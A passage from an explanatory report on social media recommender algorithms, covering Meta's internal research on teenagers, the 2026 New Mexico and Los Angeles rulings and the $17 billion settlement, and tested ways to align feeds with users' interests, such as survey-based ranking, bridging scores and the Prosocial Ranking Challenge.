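| Longer visits | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications | Wanted |
| Compulsive use and late nights among teenagers | The same features, together with ranking | Known, and the features kept |
| Suggestions of teenagers' accounts to adults who seek out children | Learned | Probably unexpected, known by 2019 |
| Higher ranking for divisive posts on Facebook | Weights that staff chose, applied to learned predictions | Discovered within a year of the 2018 change, partly kept |
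| Misleading thumbnails on YouTube | Learned from clicks | Discovered, then reduced from 2012 |
| Racial patterns in Netflix's thumbnails | Learned from viewing | Probably unexpected |
| More extreme tastes | Learned, if it happens at all | No evidence that any company wanted it |

Susan Wojcicki, who led YouTube, feared that its target of a billion hours a day could do harm if the company managed it badly. This is the clearest case of a company's leader foreseeing a risk.

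### Scroll, autoplay and notifications

Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever someone nears the bottom of the page, and autoplay starts the next video without a tap. Engineers designed both features, so a company can hardly claim that they were unexpected results of an algorithm.

The fullest account of what Meta's staff knew is the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the ruling in a lawsuit that the state of New Mexico brought against the company. It describes a Meta presentation from May 2020 in which arrows lead from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Staff clearly understood that notifications bring people back. (Over a longer period the diagram may be wrong, since people in Facebook's year-long test who got fewer notifications ended up using it more.)

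Meta's staff also knew that some people stayed when they would rather have left. Several witnesses described an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like". The 2020 presentation, which drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of Meta's own studies, said that emotion, novelty and reward mainly drive teenagers' decisions, and that this made teenagers "very vulnerable" while the part of the brain that handles judgment was still maturing.

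In August 2022, Meta staff reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours that probably cut into their sleep. Meta kept the features, so compulsive use looks like a side effect the company knew about and accepted.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. "Associated with problematic use" isn't a diagnosis, and a presentation on teenagers' weaknesses could help a designer protect them or exploit them. The harshest description in the ruling, that Meta knew its features were "Attention-Capture Damaging Patterns", takes its wording from the testimony of an expert witness, Damon McCoy.

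Similar accusations had been public for some time. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) reported the suing states' claim that Meta had ignored its employees' warnings about notifications and image filters.

### What the recommender learned about adults and children

The New Mexico ruling also gives an example of an effect that could arise without anyone designing it. In June 2019 Meta's staff tested what Instagram recommended to people who followed minors' accounts. Instagram suggested similar accounts and showed them photos of teenagers. Teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers". Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at the company, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including an interest in young girls.

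Collaborative filtering normally works this way. A system that suggests chess players to people who follow chess players will also suggest children to people who follow children, unless someone prevents it. Nothing in the ruling indicates that anyone at Meta wanted this.

After June 2019, though, it was no longer a surprise. Sixteen months later, an employee wrote in an internal chat that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. Neither percentage has a comparison figure. If the feature also produced 80% of harmless connections, it was popular rather than especially dangerous, but it was still the obvious place to intervene. The court credited Meta with significantly improving teenagers' protection during the lawsuit, but the lawsuit began in December 2023, more than four years after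 the tests.

Staff also knew how ranking affected teenagers in general. A June 2023 presentation noted that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms" and that teenagers had worse experiences than adults with the kinds of content and behaviour that integrity teams try to limit. People chose this objective, since an algorithm doesn't choose its own. Narayanan, who testified as an expert, said that Meta could instead ask users more often what they value, or measure value over the long run.

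### Project Mercury

Project Mercury, which Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen in 2020, is the internal study that has caused the most argument. According to court filings by American school districts, which Reuters reported in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week then felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. One employee compared keeping quiet about the results to what tobacco companies had done with their research on cigarettes.

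Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on cherry-picked quotations. The objection to the method is reasonable, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. Lawyers also choose the most damaging sentences from a very large archive, so readers see the alarmed employee but not the colleagues who disagreed.

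The 2018 deactivation experiment had already found a small improvement in well-being, and the larger one before the 2020 election found another. Project Mercury therefore adds little to what outsiders knew about the size of the harm, but it shows that the company had its own evidence and that some of its researchers believed it.

The affair could also discourage companies from studying their teenage users. Courts that punish companies for what they knew give companies a reason to avoid research that could later be used as evidence against them.

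### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman, identified as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial, according to EPIC, a privacy campaign group. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube (OpenClassActions, *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

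A finding of negligence means only that a company should have taken more care. The punitive damages are more informative about intent, because California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice in California can mean deliberately causing an injury or consciously disregarding people's safety, so the award is compatible with a company accepting a known risk without wanting to harm anybody.

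In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial and rejected their defence under Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the woman "regardless of any of the content" (quoted in The American Bazaar, 2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to Fortune (2026), so the verdict isn't final.

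### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico's case against Meta had two stages. In the first, in March 2026, a jury decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in all. The Associated Press (2026) described this as a finding that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health. The evidence at that stage mainly concerned what Meta had told the public about its risks.

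Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury, and ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which they argued a court may order to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid used the same comparison against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and adverts as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", so the ruling includes a legal finding about Meta's knowledge.

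The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must also:

- stop most notifications at night and during school hours
- hide the number of likes unless a parent allows it
- limit use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month in total
- stop recommending their accounts to adults they aren't connected with
- explain to new users how "rabbit holes" form and how to reset the algorithm

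The limit of 90 hours a month works out to three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. The 1% of New Mexico's teenagers who used Facebook most spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours in a 30-day month. They would have to cut that by at least 38%, even if they never opened Instagram.

The order does not restrict post ranking, infinite scroll or autoplay. Biedscheid agreed that these features contribute to problematic use, but he thought restricting them would probably conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Restricting them would also have put Meta at a disadvantage against rivals that weren't in court. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist, told Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, that the omission was disappointing because those features had played a very important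 role in problematic use.

Meta said it would appeal. The order lasts five years, and the clock stops during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### The trial that ended in its second week

A larger trial opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August. A lawyer for more than two dozen states told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. On 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict, the two sides settled, together with other states that had separate claims. The judge approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal case the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

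Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The company also agreed to set default time limits for teenagers and offer them a feed that isn't personalised, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). New Mexico isn't part of the deal, so its own judgment still stands.

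After the settlement, the District of Columbia's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, said that Meta had "intentionally exploited kids for profit" (quoted in News From The States). The settlement doesn't establish this. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, as Jackson (2026) points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, and it had warned that it could lose as much as $1.4 trillion. The maximum payment is about 1.2% of that. If Meta thought it had even a one-in-fifty chance of losing the full amount, settling was cheaper on average than continuing to fight the case, whether or not the accusation was true.

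The settlement also meant that Mark Zuckerberg did not have to testify in the case. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that her organisation would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew and when.

### The European findings

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design and recommender systems create. The European Commission doesn't have to prove intent, and a company that failed to foresee an effect may have broken the law by not looking for it.

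The Commission issued preliminary findings under this law against Meta in July 2026 and against TikTok the same year. The TikTok findings concerned addictive design and "rabbit holes", in which a feed shows someone more and more of the same kind of material. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether it broke the law.

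### Liability for design and liability for speech

The American cases depend on separating a platform's design from the posts it carries. EPIC compares social media to any other product, such as a car with faulty airbags. Meta calls this legal theory an attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment.

The separation between design and content works best for notifications and like counts, which Biedscheid found had the least to do with content. It is harder to maintain for infinite scroll, because people would not keep scrolling if the posts were dull. It is hardest for ranking, where the design consists of choosing which posts to show.

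In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok over a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video that its algorithm had promoted to a ten-year-old, who died. The court reasoned that the algorithm's selection was TikTok's own expression and not just someone else's post. But the First Amendment protects a company's own expression, so this reasoning also helps companies defend their algorithms on First Amendment grounds. Biedscheid faced the same difficulty in the New Mexico case. He held Meta responsible partly for the effects of its recommendations, but concluded that he probably couldn't order it to change how it ranks posts.

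Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, objects that the states used the threat of a ruinous lawsuit to obtain restrictions they couldn't have passed as laws. For example, an appeals court had provisionally blocked a California law on like counts, which was similar to one of the settlement's terms. Kosseff adds that age checks also collect information about adults, which threatens anonymous speech. Reason (2026) similarly criticized New Mexico's demands for age checks and limits on encrypted messages.

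These drawbacks are serious, and they affect people who had no say in the settlement. They are reasons to object to the remedies, but they have no bearing on whether Meta knew about the risks.

### Verdicts and scientific evidence

The Los Angeles jury decided what had happened to one woman, and a verdict isn't a scientific finding. Biedscheid did consider a whole population, relying partly on an analysis by Zachary Ward, an expert in health science. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. They would make up 21% of everyone in that age group with a mental health concern.

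To simplify the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that 30 of 100 heavy users are depressed, compared with 20 of 100 light users. The heavy users have 10 extra cases out of 50, so social media "accounts for" 20% of the depression. But this assumes that the heavy users would otherwise have had the same rate of depression as the light users. If unhappy teenagers turn to their phones for comfort, the calculation counts their unhappiness as an effect of the phone. Ward adjusted for other differences recorded in the state's survey, but could not adjust for those it left out.

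Three experts for Meta testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who weighed all the evidence together. One of these was Jean Twenge, a leading figure in the academic dispute over teenagers. He also remarked that Meta's experts don't regularly treat patients, but treating patients has little bearing on whether a study can separate cause from correlation.

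A court can't wait for researchers to agree, and under New Mexico law, something counts as a cause even if it only contributes to an injury alongside other things. That is a sensible rule for deciding who should pay, but meeting it doesn't establish how large the effect is or which feature produces it. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital media, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for any single feature will be weaker because the features affect children in combination.

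### Did the algorithms outrun their makers?

At first, the algorithms did drift from their designers' goals, in the sense that no engineer decided to suggest teenagers to groomers or to fill one person's feed with sad videos. The systems produced these patterns on their own, and staff learned of them afterwards from tests, complaints or newspapers.

That explanation gets weaker with every year that a company knows about an effect. It also never applied to infinite scroll or to the decision to rank by engagement. Zuckerberg declined to remove part of Facebook's ranking formula everywhere if that reduced interaction too much, and the company's own tests had measured both of the outcomes it was choosing between. However, staff often knew of a risk without knowing how large it was, and their managers may sincerely have doubted the research, as some independent psychologists do.

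A company that knows about an algorithm's effects may not be able to control them. After two trials, New Mexico asked Biedscheid to order changes to Meta's algorithms, and he refused partly because the requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Engineers who want a feed to serve its users have the same problem, because they must turn that aim into a number for the algorithm to raise.

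## What has been tried to bring feeds back in line with what users want?

The most direct remedy is to change the metric that the algorithm maximizes. Companies can also let users adjust their feeds, and governments can limit what companies may show. Companies, researchers and legislators have tried all three approaches, but good tests are scarce.

### Predicting survey answers

A platform can ask a random sample of users about particular posts, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add those predictions to the ranking formula. YouTube's valued watchtime works this way. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarised were already using such surveys. Most likes and clicks come from a small share of users, a problem that random sampling avoids.

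In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people would say a post was worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook's later survey model for Reels raised both ratings and engagement. But the platforms at the workshop said that only some of their survey models were associated with better long-term retention.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Would this post make people angry?" On five-point scales they rarely choose anything below 4, so YouTube once used a scale with one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, the highest being "absolutely outstanding".

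A company can also choose what to ask users based on the answers it expects. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting the posts that users rated badly then looks like the users' decision rather than the company's.

### Scoring quality

A quality score is the same for every viewer. For example, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Google pays people to rate search results. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) found that moving constructive and curious comments up the page made the discussion seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting to readers.

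Engineers can also apply such scores to the users who most need them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change at YouTube that reduced "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, a group that an average across all users would have hidden. In the two published cases with figures, on Facebook and YouTube, quality measures reduced use by about half a percent in the first month. But someone has to decide what counts as quality, and users may not agree.

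### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking looks at who approves of a post instead. It favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose that 100 liberals and 100 conservatives see each of two posts about immigration (the figures are invented):

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals who approve | 60 | 30 |
| Conservatives who approve | 5 | 25 |
| Total approvals | 65 | 55 |
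| Bridging score (the lower of the two groups) | 5 | 25 |

Ranking by total approvals puts A first, while ranking by bridging score puts B first. The size of each group also doesn't affect the bridging score. If the site had four liberals for every conservative, A would have a larger lead in total approvals, 245 to 145, but the bridging scores would stay at 5 and 25.

In 2020 Facebook found that comments that engaged a politically diverse audience were much better than those that engaged only one side, with less bullying and more helpful language. The best-known use of bridging, which means promoting content that appeals to opposing sides, is Community Notes on X. Users write corrections to posts, and the system favours notes that raters on both sides of a dispute find helpful. The Belfer Center's *How Platform Recommendation Systems Might Reduce Division and Strengthen Democracy* recommends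 bridging partly because it needs no extra censorship.

The method has obvious weaknesses. A photograph of a puppy that half of each group likes would outrank both posts about immigration, so a feed ranked only by bridging could show very little politics. Bridging rewards agreement, which is often useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so an accurate report that embarrasses one party would score as badly as A.

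### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of these ideas is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which researchers competed to design better feeds. Stray and colleagues chose three of the entries and added two designs of their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they tested all five on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer.

As in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a browser extension altered each person's feed. The control group's feeds also passed through the researchers' server but came back unchanged, so that both groups had the same delay. In the table, polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes a day across the three sites, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

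| Change to the feed | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| Move constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.06 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.06 |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30* |
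| Add news from reliable and varied sources | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.03 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.19 |

All five designs reduced polarisation slightly, and together they cut the 8.5 minutes a day that people spent on these sites in the browser by about 2%. However, people reported slightly worse experiences, such as learning fewer useful things or seeing more that upset them. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests this may be because the team hadn't tried its designs on users first, or because more news about the other side is just "kind of a downer".

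The polarisation result is fragile. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree thermometer, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 3 degrees to a rise of 0.1. About half of the narrowing came from people cooling towards their own party, which isn't what most people want from a less divisive feed. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes and found no change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy or support for political violence. Still, the result is more believable because it is similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, and because people also became slightly more trusting of others in general.

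The design closest to the immigration example used a language model to guess how much an average Republican and an average Democrat would value each post, and took the lower score. It did worst, with the smallest effect on polarisation and the largest drop in time spent on the platform. The problem may be the language model's guesses, which the team never systematically checked, rather than bridging itself.

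The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, or what anyone else posted. Stray and colleagues therefore expect larger effects if a platform adopted these designs for everyone, which is plausible but something only a platform could test.

William Brady and colleagues ran a second experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, in the eight weeks around the same election. They compared a feed ranked by engagement with a chronological feed and with one that reduces the influence of extreme users. According to Northwestern (2026), Brady's university, the engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content, while people had a positive experience with both alternatives. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* adds that the third feed's algorithm cut toxic posts, even though it was programmed only to make the feed more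 representative of the people on the network.

### Buttons and settings

A platform can give users controls to say what they want. These often work when people use them, as TikTok's "Not Interested" button did for Kaplan's test accounts. On Facebook, people use negative buttons only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company trained a model on those few signals, people rated 3.3% more posts as worth their time, and the feed contained 8–10% less viral inflammatory content.

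But few people use these controls. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of users use any control other than following an account, and between 1% and 10% of Twitter's users had opted out of its ranked feed. Making a control easier to find has increased its use by as much as ten times. Defaults matter even more. When Instagram users had to switch off like counts themselves, 0.72% did so, compared with 35% who left them off when that was the default.

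Some people also use controls to influence what others see, for instance by reporting posts they disagree with. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and found that 32 had engaged with posts, or avoided doing so, to change other people's feeds. This can sometimes help other users. In their simulation with data from a book site, fans of bestsellers who deliberately added niche books helped the system serve readers whose tastes it would otherwise have missed. But when a platform gives more weight to deliberate signals, it also gives people who organise them more power over what others see.

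### Asking in plain words

Language models can turn a written request into a ranking, so people can ask for things that a fixed menu would leave out. Facebook has offered something like this since October 2026. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions an earlier tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

People still have to make the request. Staff at the workshop doubted that users who won't press a button would write a sentence. Users may also not know what to ask for. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 young adults arranged feeds they considered better and more satisfying than one built for engagement. But they did so for an imaginary person, with a researcher present, and the study excluded anyone whose behaviour already matched their stated wishes.

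### Feeds made by others

Bluesky goes further by letting outsiders write the algorithms. Its posts travel over an open system called ATProto, so anyone can build a feed and users can choose among them. Members of the Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, free software for making such feeds, partly because people kept asking to try the experimental feeds.

This breaks the link between the ranking and the company that sells the advertising, but it doesn't determine what people will choose. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets people said they wanted, it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and a market in algorithms might supply many such feeds. Judging by Twitter, most people would also stay with whatever feed they were given first.

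### What the law requires

Because so few people change a default, a law's effect depends heavily on whether it regulates the default or only the alternatives. The EU's Digital Services Act regulates only the alternatives. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must offer at least one version of their recommender system that isn't based on profiling and make it easy to find, but users who do nothing keep the personalised feed.

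New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 regulates the default feed for children. It takes effect on 25 January 2027, six months after the state published the final rules, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Covered platforms may not show under-18s a feed based on data about them or their devices unless a parent agrees, and may not send them notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. A feed of posts from accounts the child follows can still be legal, as can search results.

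To obey the rules, platforms must check everyone's age. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) describes methods such as scanning a face or looking up where someone has used their email address. Platforms can't insist on a government ID.

NetChoice, a trade group that represents Meta, Snap and X, sued on 23 November 2026 to block the law before it takes effect. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports the group's two main arguments, that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and that age checks burden adults.

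California's similar law has already survived several challenges. In December 2024, federal judge Edward Davila blocked parts of it but left the limits on personalised feeds for minors in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Can’t Block Core of California Addictive Feeds Law* (2024). An appeals court agreed that NetChoice hadn't shown that such feeds are protected expression, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

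Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately. Meta (2025) argued that the First Amendment protects its feeds because they are edited compilations of other people's speech. The Supreme Court had said in 2024 that such compilations are protected, but it left open whether this covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. On 5 August 2026, Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block the limits for these companies too. This is a ruling on who will probably win, and the cases can continue.

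One day later, the judge in New Mexico declined to restrict Meta's ranking because he thought the First Amendment probably forbade it. The two decisions can be reconciled because California's law limits the data a feed may use, whereas New Mexico had asked a court to redesign the feed.

### Is personalisation the problem?

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, argue that laws like these target the wrong thing. In their view, the harm comes from maximising engagement, and personalisation is only a tool. A system can use personal data to show people posts in their own language or posts they have said they want. A ban on personalisation would also rule out ranking by each person's predicted survey answers.

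They are also critical of chronological feeds, the usual substitute. These feeds reward whoever posts most often, can increase exposure to abuse and untrustworthy content, and make no sense for a service such as Netflix. When people can switch back to the ranked feed, many do.

Moehring and colleagues would instead require platforms to:

- publish the data and weights in their ranking formulas, and the measures by which they judge their product teams
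- offer a choice of feeds, including one designed for users' long-term benefit, and make that one the default for minors
- keep some users off new changes for at least 12 months, publish the results and let an independent auditor check them

The last proposal would do the most to correct the short tests described earlier. Some of the group's members, including Stray, have worked on the alternatives the report recommends, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

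One argument for a ban is that it protects users from addictive feeds. Common Sense Media (2026) supports New York's rules for this reason, and on that view the law is meant to reduce use, as chronological feeds do. Limiting a feed to accounts that a teenager has chosen also stops it from using the time they spend on dieting videos to recommend more.

A ban is also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a feed uses a child's viewing history, but "long-term value" could mean almost anything, and the company would measure it itself. The courts have so far favoured the simpler rule. By the time *Better Feeds* appeared, companies had persuaded judges to suspend most of the state laws that imposed broad design duties or disclosures. But both the trial judge and the appeals court found that NetChoice hadn't made its case against California's limits on feeds.

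The two sides are closer than they sound, because Moehring and colleagues say a platform should give minors a feed that isn't personalised if it doesn't know enough about what benefits them in the long term. Few platforms could show today that they know this. The evidence available now therefore supports something like New York's default for minors, with room for a company to earn an exception. The argument against bans is much stronger for adults, who would lose useful recommendations and can decide for themselves.

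### Every new measure is another proxy

The hardest objection to everything above except the bans is that survey predictions, quality scores and bridging scores are all proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them too. For example, Facebook based the weights for meaningful social interactions partly on a survey of what people found meaningful, and the resulting ranking rewarded outrage. When the company later surveyed 100,000 people, those with the new ranking had no better general well-being than those who had kept the old one for six months.

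The Ranking Challenge nearly supplied another example. One of its classifiers was meant to detect nuance, but the researchers removed it after finding that it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had rewarded comments for scoring well on it, people would have learned to write longer ones.

A second measure can still help a lot if it fails in different ways from the first. In the earlier example, a feed shows the top 10 of 1,000 posts, all of them argument-starters with an average value of 5 out of 10. If a quality filter removes eight of the ten, very good posts take their places and the average rises to about 9. If creators then learn to disguise their posts and the filter catches only two, the average falls to 6, slightly better than with no filter.

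The objection shows that no formula will stay good without upkeep, but some can still be better than others. A company can keep surveying new samples of users, change the questions, and judge the results by a measure that the ranking doesn't directly raise, such as whether people in a year-long comparison group are glad they use the service. This work costs money every year and requires someone at the company who wants to know the results.

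### Does restraint pay in the end?

Companies would do all this willingly if better feeds earned more in the long run. According to a case for bridging published by Nieman Lab, engagement sometimes falls after a well-meant change and then slowly climbs above its old level, but platforms usually lose their nerve and stop the test too soon. The published examples fit this account, since YouTube's limits on tabloid-style videos and Facebook's reduced notifications and quality measures each benefited the platform in time.

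All three removed things that annoyed people. Removing the ranking has not brought the same benefit. In a 2018 Facebook test of a roughly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Twitter users without ranking saw far fewer tweets for years. A company can therefore expect to regain the engagement it loses by removing clickbait, but probably not what it loses by letting people leave when they have seen enough.

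The Ranking Challenge falls between these cases. Over six months, its five designs taken together reduced time on Facebook by about 7% and on Reddit by about 11%, but increased time on X by about 11%. Stray says the team doesn't know why. The increase suggests that X's own algorithm wasn't the best one for keeping people on X.
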